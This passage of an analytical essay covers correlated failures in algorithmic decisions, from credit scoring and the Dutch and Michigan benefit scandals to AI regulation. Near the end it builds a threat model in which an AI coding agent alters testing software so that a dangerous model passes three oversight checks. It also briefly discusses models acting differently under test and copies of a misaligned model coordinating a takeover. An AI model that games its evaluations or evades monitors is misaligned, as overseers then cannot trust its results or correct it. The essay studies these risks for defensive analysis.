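This makes the score noisy rather than biased. Suppose everyone in a group has a true default risk of 4%. A biased score might put them all at 7%, and a lender who discovered this could subtract three percentage points. A noisy score might put half of them at 1% and half at 7%. The average is right, but adjusting the whole group's scores by the same amount can't correct the errors, because nobody knows whose score is too high and whose is too low.

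In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured the noise in credit scores for different groups of US mortgage applicants. They linked credit reports on 50 million anonymised consumers, from 2009 to 2017, with property records and marketing data, and inferred minority status from names and addresses. Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so they looked at whether applicants fell 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans, within two years. Among people who did get mortgages, falling behind on other debts was closely related to mortgage default.

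One study measured the accuracy of VantageScore 3.0, a common credit score, by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. A 7% drop would take an AUC of 0.85, for example, to 0.79.

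Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on data from 364,979 applicants, but neither using a separate model for each group nor giving extra weight to the smaller groups did much to close the gap. Short credit histories, few accounts and past defaults explained about half of it. Some of the rest may be impossible to remove, because default may be harder to predict for people whose finances are less stable.

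Noise can shut out sound borrowers even if lenders treat scores sensibly. A sensible lender gives a noisy score less weight and relies more on the average for the group. If risk and noise are both normally distributed, as Blattner and Nelson assume, the right weight is

w = V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of true risk and N is the variance of the noise. They estimate that the noise has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. Suppose V is 1 for everyone and N is 1 for the majority, so that w is 0.5. For minority applicants, N is then 2.2² = 4.84 and w is 0.17. If two applicants both have scores 2 units safer than average, the lender should treat the majority applicant as 1 unit safer and the minority applicant as only 0.34 units safer. A lender that requires 0.5 will accept one and refuse the other, although their scores are identical. (With a cutoff below the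 average, the same effect would help some weak minority applicants.)

In Blattner and Nelson's simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone cut the gap in approval rates by about half. The simulation held everything else constant, including how lenders set prices, so the effect in a real market could differ.

### A small overcharge on many loans

Accurate scores would not end unequal treatment, because lenders also decide what to charge. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) studied US mortgages guaranteed against default by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies. The guarantee fee depends only on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers are in the same range on both measures but pay different interest rates, default risk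 cannot be the reason.

In a 2019 working paper, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) more than others on loans to buy a home, and 3.6 basis points more on loans to refinance one. On a $200,000 loan, that is about $158 a year for a purchase or $72 for a refinance. The gap remained after they accounted for differences between counties and lenders, so local costs are an unlikely explanation. Lenders may instead be charging more where borrowers have less choice or are less likely to shop around.

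The published version estimates the total cost to minority borrowers at over $450 million a year, compared with $765 million in the working paper. The working paper also found that the gap was 40% smaller among online lenders, but in the published version their gap on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was similar to that of other lenders.

In this case, the total harm is large only because there are many loans. Each borrower loses a modest sum and could avoid the loss by finding a cheaper lender.

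### Refused by every lender

Refusals are different because someone whom every lender refuses can't switch to a cheaper one. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of the applicants who would repay. If their errors are independent, 32 out of every 100,000 such applicants would be refused by all five and unable to borrow (0.2⁵, or 0.032%). If all five use the same score and cutoff, that number rises to 20,000, which is 625 times as many.

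The lenders make 100,000 wrongful refusals in both cases, and each lender has the same error rate. An auditor who examined the lenders one at a time would find no difference between the cases. In a correlated failure, many decisions go wrong together because they share a model, a score or a data source.

Real lenders fall in between, since they use different models and ask for other information, but those models may still rely on the same thin files. Suppose 10% of sound applicants have thin files, and each lender independently refuses 80% of them and 13.3% of the other sound applicants, so that it still refuses 20% overall. About 3.3% of sound applicants would then be refused by all five lenders, and nearly all of these people would have thin files. That is roughly 100 times the share that all five would refuse if their errors were fully independent.

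The lending studies did not count the people refused by every lender, but *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) counted similar shared failures among nine commercial AI systems, three for each of three tasks. In one test of speech recognition, the three systems got 22%, 26% and 47% of recordings wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. In all eleven datasets, joint failure was more common than it would have been with independent errors.

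Part of the overlap presumably arises because some recordings are harder than others. Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for this because what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another. They easily labelled a sample of face images that all three systems had misread. But in a comparison on skin images, the dermatologists succeeded and failed on the same images even more consistently than the AI models did.

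*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tests whether sharing components causes the overlap. The researchers trained models on German loan records and US census data, giving some models the same records and others separate samples of the same population. Sharing records usually led models to fail the same individuals more often, while their error rates barely changed. The experiments on shared models gave mixed results. Systems adapted from one image model, CLIP, overlapped less in their failures than systems trained from scratch, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

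Bommasani and colleagues also found more overlap when they looked at individuals than when they compared racial groups. An audit that only compares groups can therefore miss people whom every system fails.

### Can a better shared algorithm make decisions worse?

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that accepting some correlated failure in exchange for fewer mistakes overall does not always work.

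In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a more accurate ranking from a common vendor. If both use the vendor, the firm that hires second gets the second name on the list its rival has used. If both rely on staff, that firm has its own list, and the top name on it can be a better choice than the second name on a list the rival has already hired from. They show that under two general conditions there is always some level of vendor accuracy at which each firm gains by using the vendor, whatever the other firm does, but both would do better if neither used it.

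This need not happen at every level of accuracy. If the vendor's ranking were nearly perfect, the firms would hire the two best people. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds that in one kind of hiring market the total loss has an upper limit and does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But a few people can still be unable to get hired anywhere, even when overall welfare is high.

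### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Recent measurements suggest that using models from different companies gives institutions less protection against monoculture than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

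Language models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) analysed predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If three equally good forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance to (1 + 2*r*)/3 of a single forecaster's. For these models that is 0.85, so asking all three is hardly better than asking one. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 the same formula gives 0.47. The human range comes from earlier research, so different questions may account for some of the contrast.

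Voting can fail for the same reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote did not reveal which one.

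These figures probably overstate how many flaws are specific to the models and shared between them, since some wrong answers are plausible enough that people would choose them too. A high correlation can also matter less if errors are rare. Two models that are each wrong on 3% of cases, always the same ones, fail together on 3% of cases, while two models that are each wrong on 20% of cases, independently, fail together on 4%.

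Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated errors affect job applicants. In the simulation, twenty firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants whom a language model ranked highest. If the rankings were random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random, around 20% got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates.

Monoculture also had benefits in the simulation. When firms adjusted their offers to fill a fixed number of jobs, applicants who were hired tended to get a job at a firm they liked better if all the firms used the same model. Applying to many firms also gave less of an advantage, which helps people who have time to apply to only a few. The benefit to successful applicants may not extend to credit, because lenders don't necessarily have a fixed number of loans to make. A lender that refuses a sound borrower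 may not lend to someone else instead.

### The law on scores and discriminatory effects

European data protection law forbids automated decisions that significantly affect a person, with some exceptions. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores but leaves the lending decision to banks. Even so, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023) that a score is itself an automated decision if banks give it "a determining role" in granting credit, according to the court's press release. The test in the formal ruling, which the law firm Michalsons sets out, is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, a German court still had to decide whether SCHUFA's score had played that role and whether an exception applied.

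The ruling matters for correlated failure because it lets people challenge a shared flaw at its source. A successful case against a credit bureau could change a score that many banks use, while a case against one bank might not affect the others. But the rule concerns decisions about individuals, so it would not obviously cover an AI model that gave a thousand companies the same bad engineering advice.

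In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that ended its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). A lending practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group without a legitimate business reason, whether or not anyone intended it. Investigators look for this in statistics on many decisions, which can reveal a flaw that no single refusal would.

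The rule took effect on 21 July, but it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading of the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the civil rights group National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October to stop the changes. It is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans but not car loans or credit cards.

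Even the old rule might not have done much to restrict noisy scores. Predicting default is a legitimate business reason for using a score, and a score can predict default well enough to be useful even if it is less accurate for people with thin credit files.

### From lenders to copies of one model

The arithmetic of correlated failure applies to any decisions that share a flaw, including those of advanced AI. The evidence on what causes real systems to share flaws is weaker. Blattner and Nelson traced much of the noise in credit scores to the underlying credit files, but the experiments with shared models gave conflicting results.

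Advanced AI is likely to meet the conditions for correlated failure, perhaps more strongly than lending does. Lenders that buy the same score can still choose different cutoffs, while institutions that use the same AI model may rely on copies of it for the whole decision. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have AI agents order their medicines, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing badly on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 hospitals fail each day and the other 990 can send them supplies. Suppose instead that every failure comes from one shared flaw, which appears when a supplier changes the format of its data. On 99 days out of 100 nothing goes wrong, and on the remaining day all 1,000 hospitals fail. The average is still 10 failures a day, but when they happen, there is no working hospital left to send supplies.

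Here scale does change the kind of harm, because it removes the people who would have helped. Scale also gives the accumulative view a mechanism by which many institutions could fail at about the same time. Actual hospitals would give their agents different instructions and data, so some would probably avoid the failure. But agents that react to each other could fail together even without a shared flaw. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents that trade electricity follow one another and make the market unstable.

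The comparison with credit scoring does not extend to deliberate action. Credit scores do not act, so they provide no evidence about whether copies of a model could coordinate. If 1,000 copies misread the same data, they may make identical mistakes without following a plan. To take control of an institution, copies would have to do different things in the right order and adapt when people resisted. Copies with the same misaligned goal might manage this with little communication, since each could predict what the others would do.

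A single model is also easier to inspect and repair. If five lenders use five different scores, improving one may do little for the people whom all five fail. Toups and colleagues followed the commercial AI systems in their study over three years and found that when one improved, on average only 10% of the improvement was on items that all its rivals got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. In one case, Amazon's system corrected 303 errors, none of them on an item that both its rivals had got wrong.

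When many users share a model, one repair can reach all of them, but someone must first find the flaw, and a bad repair would also reach everyone. Retraining cannot repair some flaws because the information is missing, as Blattner and Nelson found with thin credit files. A lender can ask an applicant with a thin file for proof of rent payments. The developer of an AI model that is unreliable in a kind of emergency that has never happened may have no equivalent records to ask for.

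## Who notices harm and who answers for it

The people a system harms are often the first to notice it failing. A bank can study its own figures without learning that its model refuses the same people as every other bank's model, but those people know that nobody will lend to them. If their complaints reach someone who has to act on them, the failure may stay small. The records of a Dutch case and an American one are good enough to measure how long complaints took to reach such a person.

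### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and pay the rest of the cost themselves. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes a self-learning model that the tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to flag possibly fraudulent claims. Officials checked the highest-scoring claims by hand, without knowing why the scores were high.

Frimpong writes that the model treated dual nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch data protection authority, which investigated in 2020, found instead that the model considered whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that the tax authority separately kept unlawful records of second nationalities. On either account, nationality made some families more likely to face a check.

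A check could ruin a family because of the repayment rule. If parents could not prove they had paid their whole share of the cost, the authority reclaimed all of the benefit. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parents can document only €1,500 of the €2,000 they owe. They have proof for €11,500 of the €12,000, so under a proportional rule they would repay €417, about 4% of the benefit, but under the all-or-nothing rule they had to repay €10,000. Officials also refused ordinary payment plans to parents they thought had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

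The score influenced whom officials checked, and the repayment rule turned a missing receipt into a debt of thousands of euros. A model that ignored nationality would have spread those debts more evenly without making them smaller. Some cases began without the model, when investigators suspected a childminding agency and stopped benefits to the parents who used it. That makes it hard to say how much of the harm the model caused.

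In 2014 the authority stopped paying more than 200 families who used one such agency in Eindhoven, and parents began to object. In March 2017 a legal adviser inside the authority wrote that it had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them, but the memo did not become public until late 2020. The National Ombudsman publicly criticised the authority in August 2017 and also recommended compensation. The repayment rule stayed in force until October 2019, when the highest administrative court, which had upheld it for years, changed its reading of the law.

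According to Frimpong, a parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, often demanding tens of thousands of euros from them. The government promised each wronged family at least €30,000 and resigned in January 2021. Later that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress payments.

Compensation could not make up for some losses. Youth protection services removed children from affected families in more than 1,600 cases. Frimpong attributes the removals to the families' financial and administrative troubles, although the total does not show how many children the services would have removed anyway.

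### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The state was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis, and auditors had found that the agency had collected no fraud penalties for over three years (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

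*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, explains how MiDAS decided who had committed fraud. If someone earned wages during a quarter but reported no income for one or more weeks of it, MiDAS automatically found fraud. A person who worked in January and February, lost the job and truthfully reported no income in March could therefore count as a fraudster. Like Robodebt, MiDAS ignored when people had earned their money.

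MiDAS sent people it suspected of fraud a multiple-choice questionnaire through an online account and treated a failure to reply as fraud. People then had 30 days to appeal. Many had already found work by the time the program flagged them, so they had little reason to check the account.

Appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit reported by FOX 17 (2016). The backlog was an early sign of trouble, but an ambiguous one, because it included disputes unrelated to fraud. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions around August, four months after the peak and 22 months after the launch.

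Most people whom MiDAS accused of fraud never appealed. The State of Michigan reported that appeals had settled 4,955 fraud cases from the period, and that in another 62,784 people had either accepted the finding or missed their chance to contest it. Appeals settled only about 7% of these cases, so an official who judged the system by its appeals would have missed nearly all of its victims.

The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from the agency's first review. According to Michigan Building Trades (2017), the agency re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 computer-flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965. The larger review of the 62,784 unappealed cases gives a better picture of the whole system. The agency reversed 85% of the fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of those it had referred to an investigator. Investigators may have received a different mix of cases, so the gap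 does not measure how much they helped, but a human check clearly left many errors in place. (A reversal means only that the agency withdrew the finding of fraud. Some of these people may have received too much money by mistake.)

That review overturned 43,928 findings and led to refunds of $20.8 million in 2017, according to SBAM, a Michigan small business association. Carr reports that by then people had also gone through foreclosures, bankruptcies and car repossessions, and that some victims were still failing credit checks in 2024.

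Compensation for those losses depended on a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which three claimants brought in 2015. In 2019 the state's supreme court let it proceed, but only for people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, because claimants had six months to file. This excluded people who had lost money in the system's first 17 months. In July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, which it had never specifically held before (Bloomberg Law, *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings*, 2022).

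The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022), and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people qualified, for an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal costs. Carr estimates that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, so about 1 in 13 shared in the settlement. Replacing the computer system was to cost $78 million, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

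### Where the time went

| Step | Dutch childcare benefits | Michigan's MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful decisions begin | By 2014 | October 2013 |
| A warning is visible outside the office concerned | August 2017, about 3 years later | April 2015, 18 months later |
| The practice stops | October 2019, 26 months later | August 2015, 4 months later |
| An official body measures the damage | December 2020, 14 months later | Late 2016, over a year later |
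| Victims receive the main compensation | From 2021, within about a year for some | From 2024, about 7 years later |

Michigan stopped the practice much sooner than the Netherlands but took longer to pay for the damage. Both delays mattered to the families. For catastrophic risk, the delay in stopping matters far more than the delay in paying, because the harm keeps growing until the practice stops.

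The Dutch case also shows that publicizing a harm does not necessarily correct it. The Ombudsman reported the problem to the authority, ministers and parliament but could only recommend a change, and the rule lasted another two years. In Michigan, the cause of the correction is less clear from the record. The agency's director testified that she ordered the change because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. The appeals may have prompted those staff to look, but nothing in her account establishes that.

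### How responsibility disappears

Another group of Michigan claimants sued three contractors and nineteen agency employees in federal court. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* records how each defendant described their part:

- Two contractors that had helped to develop and introduce the system, FAST and CSG, argued that the claimants had suffered no injury, that the companies had not caused one, and that as private firms they could not violate anyone's constitutional rights.
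- The official in charge of policy, a lawyer, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody had listened. He had not reviewed whether some of the forms were legally adequate.
- The agency's director, whose name appeared on the fraud notices, said she had been unaware of any problems despite the bad press. When the US Department of Labor objected to automated fraud findings in September 2015, she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.
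- The head of collections had no part in deciding who had committed fraud and no power to stop collecting. Her staff told callers who disputed a debt to hang up and ring a different number.
- The bankruptcy unit sent claimants' files to the attorney general's office without checking whether the fraud findings were valid, since the lawyers there would decide what to do.

Several of these people were probably right about the limits of their jobs. A debt collection clerk cannot rehear every case. But a wrongly accused person could contact everyone on the list without finding anyone who had to look at the evidence.

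The judge dismissed the claims against three managers but let those against the director, the policy chief and the two contractors continue. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit granted the director and the policy chief qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. The trial judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and the four remaining claimants had all received notice and a chance to appeal before the state took their money. No earlier case had established that such notices were inadequate. Ten years after the launch, the claims against the contractors were still pending.

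In the Netherlands, officials could say they were applying the law, and judges deferred for years to the tax authority's reading of it. Ministers relied on officials, and members of parliament had demanded a harder line after a 2013 scandal about benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs. The inquiry criticised all four groups. The cabinet resigned, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government.

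An accountability gap is a harm that no person or body can be made to explain, repair or answer for. Neither case was a complete gap, because auditors and a parliamentary inquiry obtained explanations and both governments paid at least some victims. The gap was widest in answering for the harm, since few of the people who ran either system suffered any lasting consequence. There was also a wide gap in explanation while the systems were running, when an explanation might have prevented further harm.

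### How institutions respond to complaints

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes over AI drawn from news coverage, earlier research and the AI Incident Database. They found four kinds of challengers: affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers' and professional bodies, and regulators. By their coding, only two of the 43 disputes involved affected individuals without any organisation behind them.

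Institutions responded by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, limiting who could challenge them, defending the algorithm, withholding information, or making small concessions and delaying the rest. Air Canada denied responsibility when a customer complained that its chatbot had given wrong information about fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but still had to pay. The state of Idaho withheld information by calling the formula behind its cuts to disabled people's care budgets a trade secret. Claimants sued in 2012 and won a settlement in 2017 that required a new system. In 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt because it had not finished that system.

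Of the 43 disputes, 13 ended in the year they began, 14 lasted between one and eight years, and 16 were still open in 2026. The quick ones include disputes over England's exam grades and a Stanford algorithm that ranked frontline hospital staff too low for COVID-19 vaccines. Pi and colleagues say these ended quickly because the harm was immediate and easy to trace and there was a cheap alternative. All five disputes about welfare payments or Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, lasted at least five years.

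The durations are rough. For instance, the coding lists a wage dispute at McDonald's as ending in its first year, but the accompanying summary describes the proceedings as ongoing. Pi and colleagues chose cases for variety and stopped when new ones added no new categories, so the collection is a good guide to what institutions do when people challenge them, but not to how often they do it.

### Does access to evidence help people win?

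A person who knows why a program refused them may still be unable to prove the decision was wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) tested whether access to evidence is associated with winning, using 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025. Evidence includes the data a system used, its outputs and how it worked. Winning means a judgment or order, a formal finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

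| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the 120 finished cases, people with some access to evidence won 93% of the time (101 of 109) and people with none won 9% (1 of 11). Good explanations made no visible difference, since people with access to evidence won 94% of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All six cases that Stewart lists as lost despite full access were against online platforms, which Section 230, a US law, protects from many claims over what users post.

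Stewart says the pattern does not show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may grant access when a case already looks strong. The coding of borderline cases adds to the problem. Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about how the system behaved, and as having none if their claims were general, but people with specific claims would do better in court regardless of access.

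One person did all the coding, and the paper is inconsistent in places. The text lists three failed cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as having evidence, but the appendix lists all three as having none. Following the appendix would change the success rate for cases without evidence from 1 in 11 to 1 in 14, so this error hardly affects the result.

A bigger limitation is how Stewart's list defines success. It classes MiDAS, the Dutch scandal and Robodebt as successes with full access to evidence. All three are successes in the sense that a government eventually paid or admitted fault, but the measure doesn't account for how long people waited or how many got nothing.

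Both collections contain only cases that became known. Neither Pi and colleagues nor Stewart could include people who never learned that an algorithm had made a decision, or who gave up after one telephone call. Niu had the same difficulty telling an absence of failures from an absence of reports in national statistics.

Stewart proposes that people should be able to rerun a decision up to about 50 times with altered details to see whether the outcome changes. For example, someone rejected for a job could check for age discrimination by changing only their graduation year. Such tests would have exposed MiDAS quickly, but they would be less reliable for an advanced AI model that can recognise a test. Stewart worries that companies might make systems behave better during these tests, and a model could also change its behaviour in this way without the company's knowledge.

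### Who must answer for advanced AI now

The European Union's AI Act gives several groups a way to report problems. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act's rules can complain to a national authority. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the European Commission about the model's developer, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to wider dangers. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents.

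Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to act on what it hears by evaluating general-purpose models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers think the law does not cover such tests because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could not use its powers in response to some of the clearest early warnings so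 far.

Fines do not compensate victims, but the EU's revised product liability directive provides for compensation and is due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injury, property damage and lost data caused by defects, even if they were not careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, which removes one of the obstacles Stewart describes. Victims must still know that they have suffered a loss and which product caused it.

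The United States has no equivalent federal law for advanced AI. Victims mostly rely on ordinary state law, under which they often have to prove that a company was careless or its product defective. California requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and lets members of the public send reports. But its definition of such incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers. The false tip that Philadelphia's police learned of after 81 days injured nobody, so it would probably not count. The high threshold spares officials from trivial reports but also excludes many small failures that could be early signs of a large one.

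Members of Congress had put forward three major AI bills by 4 December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

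The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, deals most directly with the accountability gap. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a developer's agent broke into a hospital's computers, the developer could no longer avoid liability by saying that nobody had told the agent to do it. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could inspect incident records themselves instead of relying on what the company chose to send. Australia's Ombudsman made a similar mistake over Robodebt. The evaluators would still need the authority to act on what they found and enough independence to use it. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until mid-2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

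### When complaints give warning in time

The Dutch and Michigan records show that complaints contained accurate information about a fault long before anyone repaired it. It is less clear from these records why institutions eventually responded, since staff warnings, court rulings and press coverage all played a part. The records therefore support using complaints to detect harm, but not relying on them to stop it.

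Complaints can also help contain harm from advanced AI when the harm starts small, the victims notice it, and someone with authority sees the reports together. Suppose an AI agent that handles prescriptions starts making a dangerous mistake and harms 200 patients at 50 clinics in its first month. If 7% of them complain, about the share of Michigan's fraud findings that went through an appeal, that makes 14 complaints. At least 36 clinics will receive none, and most of the others will receive only one. A regulator who receives all 14 can see a pattern and suspend the agent before it spreads to the rest of the country.

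Advanced AI could strengthen or weaken this safeguard. A model can read millions of complaints and group the ones that describe the same fault, which might have revealed MiDAS's error within weeks. But an organisation may also let AI agents answer complaints and summarise them for managers. If the same model makes decisions and judges complaints about them, it may repeat its mistakes.

Complaints give no useful warning of some harms. An attack that disables a power grid in an hour leaves no time for anyone to act on a complaint. People also can't complain about harm they haven't noticed, as when an AI agent copies a company's files without disturbing them. Other actions, such as training a model that could help make a biological weapon, raise the risk to everybody without yet injuring anyone, so people can protest but cannot point to a loss. Pi and colleagues include two such protests, a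 2023 open letter that called for a pause in large AI experiments and a hunger strike against Anthropic, and record no substantive result for either. They suggest that demands are harder to win when the harm has not yet happened and the demand threatens an industry's main business.

Liability has a similar limit. It can deter carelessness when a company expects to survive and pay, but a company worth $500 billion could pay at most a tenth of a $5 trillion loss. Payment also could not undo deaths, just as €30,000 could not restore the years a Dutch family had spent apart. A rule against irreversible harm has to take effect before the loss, for example by requiring approval before release or letting evaluators stop a dangerous test.

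## Building a threat model from harm cases

A rule that lets evaluators stop a dangerous test only helps if they learn that the test is dangerous. Suppose an AI company uses thousands of agents in its own research to write code, run experiments and maintain the software that tests its next model. One agent changes that software, and a dangerous model then gets the same scores as a safe one. The company relies on three checks to catch a serious fault like this: an automated monitor scans the agents' activity, an employee reviews their changes, and an outside evaluator examines the test results before release.

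The scenario is invented, but its setting is realistic. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a similar setting from documents that AI companies have published about their own coding agents.

### Three checks and one wrong account

If each of three checks misses 10% of serious faults and the misses are independent, 0.1% of serious faults get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). With 100 serious faults a year, one would get through about every ten years.

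Now suppose that in 20% of cases all three checks rely on the same wrong account from the company. Its documents might say, for example, that agents have no access to the testing software. Nobody then looks for changes to it, and all three checks miss the fault. In the other 80% of cases they still fail independently, so the share of faults that gets past all of them is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.2008

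or 20.08%. That is about 200 times as many, or 20 faults a year instead of one a decade.

Part of the increase comes from each check getting worse. A check that misses every fault in the 20% and a tenth of the rest misses 28% overall, and three independent checks with that miss rate would all miss 2.2% of faults. The shared account multiplies that figure by about nine. Even if each check still missed only 10% of faults, with half of those misses caused by the wrong account, all three would miss about 5% of faults, which is 50 times the 0.1% expected from independent checks.

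This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards that people had counted as separate. Guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines such failures as dependent failures whose causes the analyst has not explicitly included in the model of the system. In the example, the analyst has drawn three boxes for the checks and none for the company's account. (Correlated failure, as when lenders refuse the same borrowers because they share a score, is the broader idea.)

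The calculation also shows which repairs are worth paying for:

| Change to the three checks | Faults that every check misses |
|---|---|
| None | 20.08% |
| Halve each check's own miss rate, to 5% | 20.01% |
| Add a fourth check that relies on the same account | 20.01% |
| Add a fourth check with its own information, which misses half of all faults | 10.04% |
| Add a fourth check with its own information, which misses 10% | 2.01% |

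A mediocre check with its own source of information is far more useful here than an excellent one that relies on the company's account.

All these figures are illustrative. The harm cases support the structure of the calculation because they show that overseers can share a wrong account. Australia's Ombudsman relied on the departments it was investigating, and ministers then took its report as independent confirmation. The cases do not support the 20% figure, because one well-documented failure doesn't show how often this happens.

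Nuclear engineers estimate such numbers from data. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search power plants' failure reports for common-cause events and enter them in a database, according to a later Nuclear Regulatory Commission report. An AI company could make a rough estimate by planting harmless faults. Suppose each check misses 28% of 200 planted faults. If the checks failed independently, all three would miss about 4 of them, so a count of 40 would point to a shared cause. The exercise would still not reveal any weakness that the people planting the faults share, such as belief in the wrong account.

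### Evidence that separate checkers fail together

Software engineers once hoped to make failures independent by having several people write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Knight and Leveson's 1986 test of this idea. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities worked from one specification without communicating. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if failures were independent.

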